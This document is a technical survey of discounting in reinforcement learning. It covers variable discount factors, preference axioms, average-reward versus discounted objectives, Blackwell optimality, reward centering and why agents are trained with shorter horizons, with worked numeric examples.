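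If some factors equal 1, the return could be infinite. White proves that a policy's value is finite if there are finitely many states, the policy keeps returning to all of them, and it sometimes makes a transition with a factor below 1. In the proof, White multiplies each transition probability by its factor. Powers of the resulting matrix give the average weight that remains after many steps, and one reduced entry is enough to make this weight shrink to zero. In the chain, a policy that moves back and forth between the first two states never uses the final transition, so its value is minus infinity.

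### A set of preferences that no single γ fits

White's argument for variable factors is mostly practical. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a rational agent could need them. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb up.

| Plan | Intended value | Value with γ = 0.9 |
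|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, wait one step, jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, wait one step, jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

The first five values determine the rewards. Waiting on the high path satisfies 60 = R + 0.9 × 70, so each step there gives R = −3, and staying forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. The same calculation gives −2 per step and −20 in total for the middle path. The last two plans are therefore in the wrong order. Changing γ doesn't correct this, since the middle path's reward per step always exceeds the high path's by 10(1 − γ).

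Separate discount factors fit all seven values. For instance, a step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, while a step on the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875.

The difference would not affect a perfect agent. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, one set of rewards gives the intended best policy and the intended value for every first action followed by that policy. The errors affect only worse plans, but these matter to an agent that is still learning. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has not yet discovered the second jump would prefer dropping to the middle path and staying there (−20) to staying high (−30), although the intended values of those plans are −2 and 50, respectively.

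### From seven axioms to a discount factor

Pitis starts from preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. He assumes that these preferences do not depend on the time or on how the agent reached the state, and adds seven axioms:

1. Asymmetry: an agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A.
2. Negative transitivity: if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
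3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than one between B and C with the same odds.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies are equally good if they lead to the same course of events, even if they differ in states the agent never reaches.
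6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for after an action the same way before and after taking it.
7. Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then another comes as close as desired in value to following the first forever, if n is large enough.

The first four axioms are a version of those John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s. They imply that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility U. Two such utilities give the same ranking only if one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant.

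By axiom 6, the utility of "take a, then follow policy Π" ranks policies in the same way as the expected utility of Π after a. So the two can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier:

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(s′, Π)

The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount factor. Both can depend on the state and action, because the argument applies to each state-action pair separately and does not require the multipliers to be equal across pairs.

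In Halevy's terms, the assumption that time does not matter is time invariance, and axiom 6 is time consistency. A sliding hyperbolic agent violates time consistency. An anchored one violates time invariance unless its state includes the time step, in which case Γ is the ratio d(t+1)/d(t).

### Factors above 1

The multiplier Γ has to be positive, but it can exceed 1, so it is not always a survival probability. Axiom 7 only requires discounting in the long run. Suppose a step on the high path gives a reward of 25 and has a factor of 1.2, but half the time the agent slips to the middle path, where it can get 80. Trying to stay high is then worth

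U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5

The value is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, while the weight grows by only 20%.

In earlier work, the economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein ruled out factors above 1 by assuming that every sequence of states and actions has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Repeating a step with a factor above 1 before some fixed future would then push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move forever. This reply supports a factor above 1 on a step that can happen only once, but it is less convincing for the slippery path, where the agent can stay up for any finite number of steps and only an endless run has probability zero.

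### Axioms about histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask when a goal can be expressed as a reward for each transition. They define a goal by preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and over lotteries between those histories. They add one axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It requires that putting a transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

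The axiom is stated in terms of lotteries. Suppose history A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t has a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.5. Then t followed by A is worth 6, and t followed by B is worth 3. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of "t then A" and a one-third chance of B is worth 5.33, and so is one with a two-thirds chance of "t then B" and a one-third chance of A. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two such lotteries. Setting B to the empty history, which has a utility of 0, gives u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Conversely, any preferences of this form satisfy the axiom.

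If γ(t) can be any positive number, the axiom means that adding the same first transition to two histories never changes which is better. This generalises stationarity, so an anchored hyperbolic agent violates the axiom unless its observations include a clock. The axiom needs an exception for transitions with a discount factor of zero, because they make the agent indifferent to everything that follows.

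A constant γ requires a stronger axiom, in which the same number works for every transition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) states this axiom.

Pitis avoids preferences over histories because it is unclear what they should take into account. For example, if a driver runs a red light and gets home safely, the history is good judged only by its outcome, but worse if we also consider what could have happened.

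### Which axioms to dispute

Bowling and colleagues show that independence fails for goals with constraints. For example, a taxi might have to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected fuel balance from going negative. Plan A earns 1 with a balance of 0, and plan B earns 2 with a balance of −1, so only A is allowed. Plan C earns 0 with a balance of 1. An equal mixture of A and C earns 0.5, and an equal mixture of B and C earns 1. Both mixtures are allowed, so the preference reverses.

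The independence axiom can also fail if the agent values randomness in its own choices, which many learning methods reward to encourage exploration. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) therefore applies the axiom only to randomness in the environment, and still derives a reward and a discount factor that depend on the state and action.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities, such as refusing any extra risk to a person no matter how large the profit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for goals that rank several rewards in order of priority. Horizon continuity rules out agents that care only about average reward, since no finite number of steps affects a long-run average.

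Axiom 6 is stricter than it looks because it compares plans before the agent sees which state it has reached. White's factors can violate it. Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal probability, with a discount factor of 1 for x and 0.5 for y. One plan earns 10 at x and nothing at y, and another earns nothing at x and 15 at y. Before the action, the plans are worth 5 and 3.75. After the action, but before the agent knows its state, they are worth 5 and 7.5, so the agent's preference reverses. The reversal is harmless if the agent will see its state before choosing, because it can then take the 10 at x and the 15 at y.

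*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the weaker condition that a plan at least as good as another in every possible next state must also be at least as good beforehand. White's factors satisfy this condition. The paper also allows preferences to depend on the past, which some goals require, such as keeping a total within a given range. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes work on such goals, in which the agent adds a running total to its state.

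### Combining objectives with different discount factors

Even if each objective satisfies the axioms, their combination may not. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent adds the two discounted values.

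| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up following the worst of the four plans. Each objective discounts exponentially, yet their sum behaves like a sliding hyperbolic function.

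Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires that the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combined agent is indifferent between options that are equally good for every objective. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. If two plans for tomorrow are equally good for play but not for work, the combined agent's preference between them depends only on work, so it has to discount the difference by work's factor. Likewise, if two plans are equally good for work but not for play, it has to use play's factor. Both requirements can be met only if the two factors are equal.

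The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step, as Moghimi and colleagues do for their network's heads. After one step, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned. With this update, the reward for playing depends on how long the agent has been running as well as on the original state. Adding one number per objective to the state makes the reward depend on the state alone again.

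The result is a committed agent, and Pitis is uneasy about letting the first step's preferences determine all later decisions, especially if the agent serves several generations of people. He suggests moving the weights partway back to their starting values at each step. A parameter η sets how much of the current weights to keep, so η = 1 gives the committed agent and η = 0 gives the naive one.

In his example, the agent's preference changes over ten steps from playing constantly to playing once every ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.20 under the first step's preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This plan is still worth 3.105 under the first step's preferences, so it keeps most of the benefit of commitment while letting the later preferences eventually take over.

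### Learning the factors from experience

The axioms allow different factors but do not determine their values. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network to set a factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. They treat the factor as a tool for better learning, not as part of the goal.

A network that learns γ(s) by reducing the prediction error, r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s), can do so by lowering γ(s), which makes the target depend less on uncertain estimates of the future. In one test, this training method produced almost the same factor in every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. A version that checked the error on separate data settled at 0.9, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments.

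Wang and colleagues instead compare r + γ(s)V(s′) with a return measured over several steps, using a separate reference discount. If r = 1, V(s′) = 10 and the measured return is 10.5, the network moves γ(s) towards 0.95. The standard deviation rose to 0.022. Differences in γ(s) between states need not reflect the task. If nothing were random and the value estimates were exact for the reference discount, that discount would fit every state perfectly.

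The method still helped in practice. On a simulated walking humanoid, SAC, a standard learning algorithm, scored 5,371 with a fixed γ and 6,908 with the learned factors. Another way of adapting the factor reached 6,606, so a large part of the gain does not depend on this training method. In a navigation task, the average safety cost fell from 52.5 to 29.4 with little change in reward, although the costs varied widely between runs. The method also outperformed ordinary SAC in a four-week trial on JD Logistics' recommendation system.

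Bounding the factors below 1 gives a simpler convergence guarantee than White's. If no factor exceeds 0.999, the Bellman update is a contraction, so the values converge for any fixed choice of factors. Wang and colleagues do not extend this proof to the full method, in which the factors and the value estimates change at the same time.

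## Whether discounted return is a genuine objective for continuing tasks

The axioms in the previous section make the discount factor γ part of an agent's preferences. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that it cannot be part of them when the agent runs indefinitely in a world with too many states to treat separately. Richard Sutton, a co-author, makes much the same case in his textbook with Andrew Barto. In their view, such an agent should maximise its average reward per step, and γ is at most a setting of the learning program. The central calculation is correct, but the conclusion also depends on how one weights the states, and other weightings are reasonable.

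### Ranking policies state by state

Discounting gives a policy a separate value in each state. An optimal policy is usually defined as one for which no other policy has a higher value in any state. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state independently.

Large tasks have too many states for this, so the agent uses function approximation. A formula with adjustable numbers, such as a neural network, computes the action from a description of the state. The formula can represent only some policies, and the optimal one is usually not among them.

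Suppose the environment alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever the agent does. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it must follow the same rule in both. Action a yields a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, while action b yields 0 in X and 1.2 in Y. The table shows the values for γ = 0.5.

| Policy | Value in X | Value in Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Always b | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
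| a in X and b in Y (not available) | 2.13 | 2.27 | 2.20 |

Neither available policy is better in both states. Choosing at random does not help, because raising the probability of a increases the value in X and lowers it in Y. Naik and colleagues conclude that the agent needs an objective function, which gives each policy a single number. Average reward is one such function, and it gives 0.5 per step for a and 0.6 for b.

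### How γ drops out

A weighted average of the state values would also give a single number. Naik and colleagues argue that in a continuing task, the weights should reflect how often the agent visits each state.

Let μ(s) be the long-run share of steps that a policy spends in state s, and let r̄ be its average reward. The visit-weighted value is J = Σ μ(s)V(s). Averaging the Bellman equation over μ turns the expected immediate reward into r̄. If the current state has distribution μ, so does the next one, because μ describes the long run. The average value of the next state is therefore J again:

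J = r̄ + γJ, so J = r̄/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by J gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, even if γ is 0. In the example, 0.5/(1 − 0.5) gives 1.00 and 0.6/(1 − 0.5) gives 1.20, as in the table.

Counting rewards leads to the same result. The reward at step 1,000 has weight 1 in the return from step 1,000, γ in the return from step 999, γ² in the return from step 998, and so on. Over a long run, every reward therefore has a total weight of 1 + γ + γ² + ….

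The identity also holds for any sliding discount function whose weights have a finite sum, with that sum replacing 1/(1−γ). A fixed horizon of ten steps gives 10r̄, and the weights 1/(1+t)² give about 1.64r̄. Hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, so the identity does not apply to them.

### Two loops

Suppose an agent returns to the same junction every two steps. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives rewards of 0 and then 2. The average rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the right loop is better by that measure.

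Always going left at the junction gives a discounted return of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²), and always going right gives 2γ/(1−γ²). A discounting agent therefore goes right only if γ exceeds 0.5. The next table uses γ = 0.4.

| Policy | Value at the junction | Halfway round the left loop | Halfway round the right loop | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.19 | 0.48 | 2.48 | 0.83 |
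| Always right | 0.95 | 0.38 | 2.38 | 1.67 |

Going left has the higher value in every state, but the lower average value when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them, because an agent that goes left spends half its time in the worst state, while one that goes right spends half its time in the best.

Naik and colleagues use a longer version of this example to show that Q-learning and similar methods do not maximise average reward. These methods choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so γ affects their behaviour even though it does not affect the visit-weighted ranking.

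The example also gives defenders of discounting a reason to reject the visit-weighted average, because it can favour a policy that is worse in every state. Averaging over visits weights every later step equally, which undoes the discounting, so someone who prefers early rewards has no reason to accept it.

### Starting states and real endings

A designer can instead weight the states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) write the objective of discounted policy gradient methods this way in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. This weighting gives each policy a single number, so discounted reinforcement learning can be an optimisation problem, contrary to the title of the 2019 paper.

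The drawback is that the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. In the example with X and Y, a is better if the chance of starting in X is above 64% and b is better otherwise, even though the agent will alternate between the two states forever. With γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 1,000 steps carry 0.004% of the total weight. An agent that can represent every policy loses nothing from this weighting, because it can act well early without acting badly later, but an agent that can represent only some policies may have to sacrifice later rewards for earlier ones. Naik and colleagues object that a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again.

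That objection does not apply if the task has a real chance of ending after each step, because γ is then part of the task. Maximising discounted return from a fixed starting distribution is also equivalent to maximising average reward in a task with random restarts. Suppose that after every step, the environment sends the agent back to a state drawn from the starting distribution with probability 1 − γ. As with a random ending, the agent's expected total reward between restarts equals the discounted return from the start. The agent takes 1/(1−γ) steps on average to earn this, so its average reward per step is 1 − γ times that return. Whether this is the right objective depends on whether the task really has such restarts or something equivalent.

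### Blackwell optimality

If γ is close enough to 1, the choice between the two objectives may not matter. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that in any task with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal in every state for all γ between some critical value and 1. This policy, now called Blackwell optimal, also maximises average reward. In the two-loop example, the critical value is 0.5.

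A critical value of γ exists because the difference between two policies' values in a state is a ratio of polynomials in γ, which can change sign only finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and one of them is always optimal under discounting. So above some γ less than 1, the ranking of any two of these policies no longer changes.

Blackwell also explained why the winner has the highest average reward. If a policy has the same average reward r̄ from every state, its discounted value splits into three parts:

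V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + v(s) + an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1

The differential value v(s) is the total amount by which the rewards after s exceed the average reward r̄. As γ approaches 1, v(s) stays fixed while r̄/(1−γ) grows without limit, so a higher average reward eventually outweighs any difference in v(s).

It is hard to know how close to 1 γ must be. Suppose both loops are equally long, but the 2 arrives n steps later than the 1 would have. The agent then chooses the right loop only if γ exceeds (1/2)^(1/n), which is 0.93 for a delay of 10 steps, 0.993 for 100 and 0.9993 for 1,000. Below that threshold, it gets half the reward it could.

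Even when the critical value is high, a lower γ may lose little reward. If the right loop gives a reward of 1.01 instead of 2, one step later than the left loop's 1, γ has to exceed 0.990 for the agent to prefer the right loop, but choosing the left loop loses only 1% of the reward.

Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical discount factor γ of about 0.83 in a small gridworld. Q-learning with γ near this value reached the best average reward and learned faster than with a higher γ. The critical value is hard to calculate even when the environment is fully known, and it differs between tasks of the same kind. Raising γ toward it does not always help, because the same policy can be optimal over several separate ranges of γ.

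### What average reward ignores

An agent that loses 1,000 on its way to the right loop has the same average reward as one that goes there directly. In general, a finite stretch of losses does not affect average reward.

Arthur Veinott proposed a series of tie-breakers in 1969. If two policies have the same average reward, the agent compares their differential values, which differ by 1,000 in this case. If these are also equal, it compares further terms in the expansion of V(s). With enough terms, this gives Blackwell optimality. The tie-breakers don't apply when one policy's average is even slightly higher. The agent therefore prefers a policy that earns an extra 0.001 per step even if it initially loses a million, which takes a billion steps to recover.

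Episodic tasks raise a similar problem. If an episode ends in a state that gives no reward forever, every policy has an average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest linking the end of each episode to the start of the next. This solves the problem but can change the goal. A policy that earns a total reward of 10 in ten steps then beats one that earns 15 in twenty, even though the second earns more per episode.

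### Which states the agent can reach

The derivation of J = r̄/(1−γ) assumed that a policy has one long-run distribution over states. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives an example where this assumption fails. Under one policy, an agent that starts in the left loop earns 1 per step forever, and one that starts in the right loop earns −1. The policy has no single average reward, so comparing it with other policies again depends on the starting state.

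Researchers usually avoid this by assuming that a policy has the same long-run distribution from every starting state. To make the best achievable average the same from every starting state, they assume that the task is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. A weaker version also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does.

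Discounted values are well defined without either assumption, but an agent that learns from a single unbroken run may still need one of them. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up after a fall. No algorithm can guarantee a good policy there, since the robot may fall before it has learned to avoid falling. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) takes a hierarchical approach to tasks that split into separate parts.

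The way a designer describes the goal can also make some states unreachable. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studies goals such as returning to a place infinitely often. It adds a small automaton to the state to track the agent's progress. An ordinary automaton can make a communicating task non-communicating, but the paper's version avoids this. In continuing tasks, the paper's method reliably found optimal policies, including where earlier discounted methods failed. Because those failures came from unreachable states, the comparison tests the automaton as well as average reward.

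### Learning without a discount factor

The average-reward version of the Bellman equation subtracts r̄ from each reward and leaves out γ:

v(s) = expected value of [r − r̄ + v(s′)]

Without γ, the update is no longer a contraction. For example, if every estimate is 5 too high, each will still be 5 too high after the update. This error does not change which action looks best, but simply repeating the update does not always converge.

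The agent also has to learn r̄. A running average of its rewards works if it follows the policy it is evaluating. If it learns about one policy while following another, as in Q-learning, the running average measures the wrong policy. Naik's Differential Q-learning instead adjusts the estimate of r̄ using the same prediction error as the action values:

error = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A positive error raises both Q(s, a) and r̄. Naik presents this as the first general method of its kind proven to converge without a reference state. A 2001 algorithm needs the designer to choose a reference state that the agent will visit often, which may require knowing much of the solution in advance.

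The proof applies only when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action. Naik notes that no guarantees extend to function approximation for methods that learn the best policy while following another. This weakens the practical case for average reward, since the argument against discounting began with function approximation.

The two approaches may also differ less in practice than in principle. In *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002) compared them using value estimates that are weighted sums of features. As γ approaches 1, the discounted method's learned values approach those of the average-reward method, apart from a constant. With suitable scaling of the feature that represents this constant, the two methods also behave similarly during learning. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy therefore doubt that the faster learning in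 some earlier average-reward experiments reflects a fundamental advantage.

### Reward centering

The constant is r̄/(1−γ). In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) keep γ but subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes most of this constant. Their example has three states in a ring, A, B and C, where moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other moves give 0, so the average reward is 1.

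| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

Only the differences in value between states matter for choosing actions. Without centering, the agent has to learn a constant of about 100 in every state before it can detect differences of 1 or 2, and small errors in that constant can hide them.

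Naik, Wan and colleagues tested centering on a task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a limited number of servers. With γ = 0.999, Q-learning learned values of about 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse at high γ, while the centered version kept improving up to γ = 1, where it becomes Differential Q-learning. In two simulated control tasks, ordinary learning also got worse at high γ, but centered learning did not.

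Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu repeated the test on a larger scale, with four standard algorithms and 15 simulated robot tasks. Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations, though some of the changes were tiny. Adding 100 to every reward lowered performance more. The added constant does not change which policy is best in a continuing task, but with γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to every value. In 13 combinations, the agent ended up worse than one acting at random.

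Centering made the algorithms insensitive to such shifts and improved the average reward on the original tasks, measured relative to a random policy. The last column excludes the swimming robot task because it has a large effect on the averages.

| Algorithm | Average improvement, all 15 tasks | Without the swimming robot |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
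| PPO | 9% | 7% |

Unlike in the smaller tasks, performance still fell as γ approached 1, though much less than without centering. The choice of γ therefore still matters when the average reward is subtracted, even if the designer cares only about average reward.

Centering is unsuitable for episodic tasks. If an agent receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches a goal, centering turns every reward into 0, and reaching the goal sooner no longer increases the return.

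### When falling over pays

Moving from episodes to average reward can also expose flaws in the reward function. In an episodic task, a robot that falls loses all later rewards in that episode. In a continuing task, it returns to its starting position and keeps collecting rewards, so the only consequences of a fall are the lost time and whatever penalty the designer sets.

Wan and colleagues compared continuing and episodic training with a penalty of 10 per fall. A humanoid robot trained with SAC in the continuing setting received a reward of 8.0 per step and needed 164 resets in 10,000 steps, while a robot trained on episodes received 6.2 and needed about one reset. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the continuing robot's resets from 215 to two, with almost no loss of reward excluding the penalties.

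*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which Hopper can maximise its average reward by diving forward, falling, and starting again, because diving is faster than hopping. After the researchers removed the constant reward for each step and added a penalty for falling, training without episodes worked as well as training with them.

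## Why agents are trained with a shorter horizon than they are judged by

Researchers usually train reinforcement learning agents on one objective and score them on another. An agent that learns to play a video game or walk in a simulator typically trains with a discount factor γ of around 0.99, but its published score is its undiscounted total reward. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a reward on the last step is weighted by about 0.00004 in training and by 1 in the score.

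Researchers generally find a good value of γ by trial and error. In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent solved one large maze 87% of the time with γ = 0.99, but 66% with 0.98 and 51% with 0.995. Another setting changed along with γ, so γ may not explain the whole difference. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with a γ below 1, even if the objective includes no discounting.

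### Less noise and faster learning

Suppose every reward includes independent noise with a variance of 1. Over a long task, the variance of the discounted return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²), which is 5.3 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 1 and 1,000 steps, it is 1,000. If an action raises the immediate reward by 1, the agent has to detect that difference in noise with a standard deviation of 2.3, 7.1 or 32, respectively. A lower γ makes the difference easier to detect, but it also introduces bias, because the agent undervalues actions whose rewards come late.

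A lower γ also speeds up planning, because repeated Bellman updates shrink errors faster. Reducing an error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 updates with γ = 0.9 and at most 459 with γ = 0.99.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether noise is the only reason to train with a shorter horizon. They used PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the values the actor learns from. On simulated robot tasks scored without discounting, they gave the critic a γ of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1, and the best γ was always below 1.

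Zhang and colleagues then reduced the noise by giving the critic extra samples from each state. With γ = 0.99 this did little harm, but with γ = 1 it significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks. They infer that a critic with a longer horizon generalises less well to states it has not trained on. They also tested a fixed horizon in place of discounting, and an intermediate horizon usually worked best. But when the network learned values for every horizon up to 1,024 steps at once, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. As with the Atari agents of Fedus and colleagues, learning over many horizons seems to give the network a better representation of the task.

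### Tetris with a horizon of seven moves

A cleared line in Tetris counts the same whenever it happens, so the natural discount factor is 1. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, by Petrik and Scherrer, reports that a player trained with γ = 1 cleared about 4,000 lines per game. Players trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight moves, cleared slightly more than 20,000.

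An agent trained with a lower γ than it is judged by loses value in two ways. The discount error is the value lost by looking less far ahead, and the approximation error is the value lost by estimating values imperfectly. The standard bound on the approximation error grows roughly like 1/(1−γ)³, so lowering γ can reduce this bound by more than the discount error rises. If the agent is judged by γ = 0.9 and each round of estimation is wrong by up to 1% of the largest possible value, the combined bound is lowest when the agent is trained with γ = 0.77.

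But Petrik and Scherrer show that the standard bound is much larger than the actual approximation error when γ is close to 1. They therefore add an explanation based on how rarely rewards occur in Tetris. The board is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. Estimation errors, however, can affect every move. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 to the total weight of an error at every move, but only 36 to the total weight of a reward every 2.5 moves.

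This still does not fully explain the result. By these figures, the lower γ is better only if approximation errors reduce the score by at least 36/90, or 0.4, lines per move, which is the most a perfect player could earn.

### Overfitting to a small sample

An agent may also plan with a model of the environment estimated from limited data. A long horizon then lets it exploit chance patterns in the data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) compares this to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits noise in a small sample.

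In their analogy, γ controls how many policies the agent effectively chooses between. Suppose the rewards are known but the transitions are not. With γ = 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward, whatever the transitions are. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transitions, and any policy that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. For example, take any environment in which a policy is optimal for γ = 0.9. If the agent instead stays where it is ten times out of eleven, the same policy is optimal for γ = 0.99, because the slower movement offsets the higher γ. With ten states and two actions, the number of policies that could be optimal grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible.

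Let γₑ be the discount factor used for scoring and γ the lower one used for planning. R is the largest reward, and the agent has n samples of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning with γ in the estimated model is at most

R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n))

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and P the number of candidate policies. The proof compares the truly best policy with the policy the agent finds:

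1. Measure the truly best policy with γ instead of γₑ. This lowers its value by at most R/(1−γₑ) − R/(1−γ), which is the first term of the bound.
2. Replace it with the best policy for γ, which has at least as high a value by that measure.
3. Compare that policy with the one the agent finds in the estimated model. The second term limits this gap. It contains 1/(1−γ)² because errors in the model affect values as large as R/(1−γ) and can build up over 1/(1−γ) steps.
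4. Measure the agent's policy with γₑ again. Its value cannot fall, because the rewards are never negative.

For γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, the first term is 100R − 10R = 90R. A policy can be worth at most 100R, so the bound allows an agent that plans with the shorter horizon to lose most of the possible value. If the agent plans with γ = 0.99 instead, the first term is zero but the second is about a hundred times larger. The table gives the bound for ten states, two actions and δ = 5%, counting all 1,024 policies as candidates.

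| Samples of each action in each state | Bound with γ = 0.9 | Bound with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95R | 522R |
| 100,000 | 92R | 165R |
| 1,000,000 | 90.5R | 52R |

More data shrinks only the second term, so the best planning γ rises towards γₑ. In this example, the bound for γ = 0.99 becomes the smaller one once n exceeds about 330,000. These bounds are far too loose for choosing γ in practice, since any bound above 100R is uninformative.

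The effect itself appears with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 runs of ten steps each, or at most 25 samples per state-action pair on average. They scored policies with γₑ = 0.99. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data in almost every environment, but its average stayed well below 0.99. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data.

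### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower γ has the same effect as a familiar remedy for overfitting. A regulariser is a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Take the temporal-difference error with γ = 0.9 and rewrite it in terms of 0.99:

r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s) = (1/1.1) × [1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1V(s)]

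The bracket is an ordinary error for γ = 0.99, with rewards 10% larger and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty of 0.05 × V(s)² would produce the same pull. For a steady reward of 1, both sides are zero when V = 10. Without the penalty, the enlarged reward would give a value of 110 for γ = 0.99.

Amit and colleagues tested this by averaging results across 1,000 random four-by-four gridworlds. With little data, a lower γ gave more accurate estimates of values defined by γ = 0.99. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters helped about as much. Both methods worked better when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid.

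They also trained simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, for at most 200,000 steps. For each setting they trained 20 agents and scored them by undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with fewer steps. The results varied widely between robots, and sometimes the ordinary penalty helped more.

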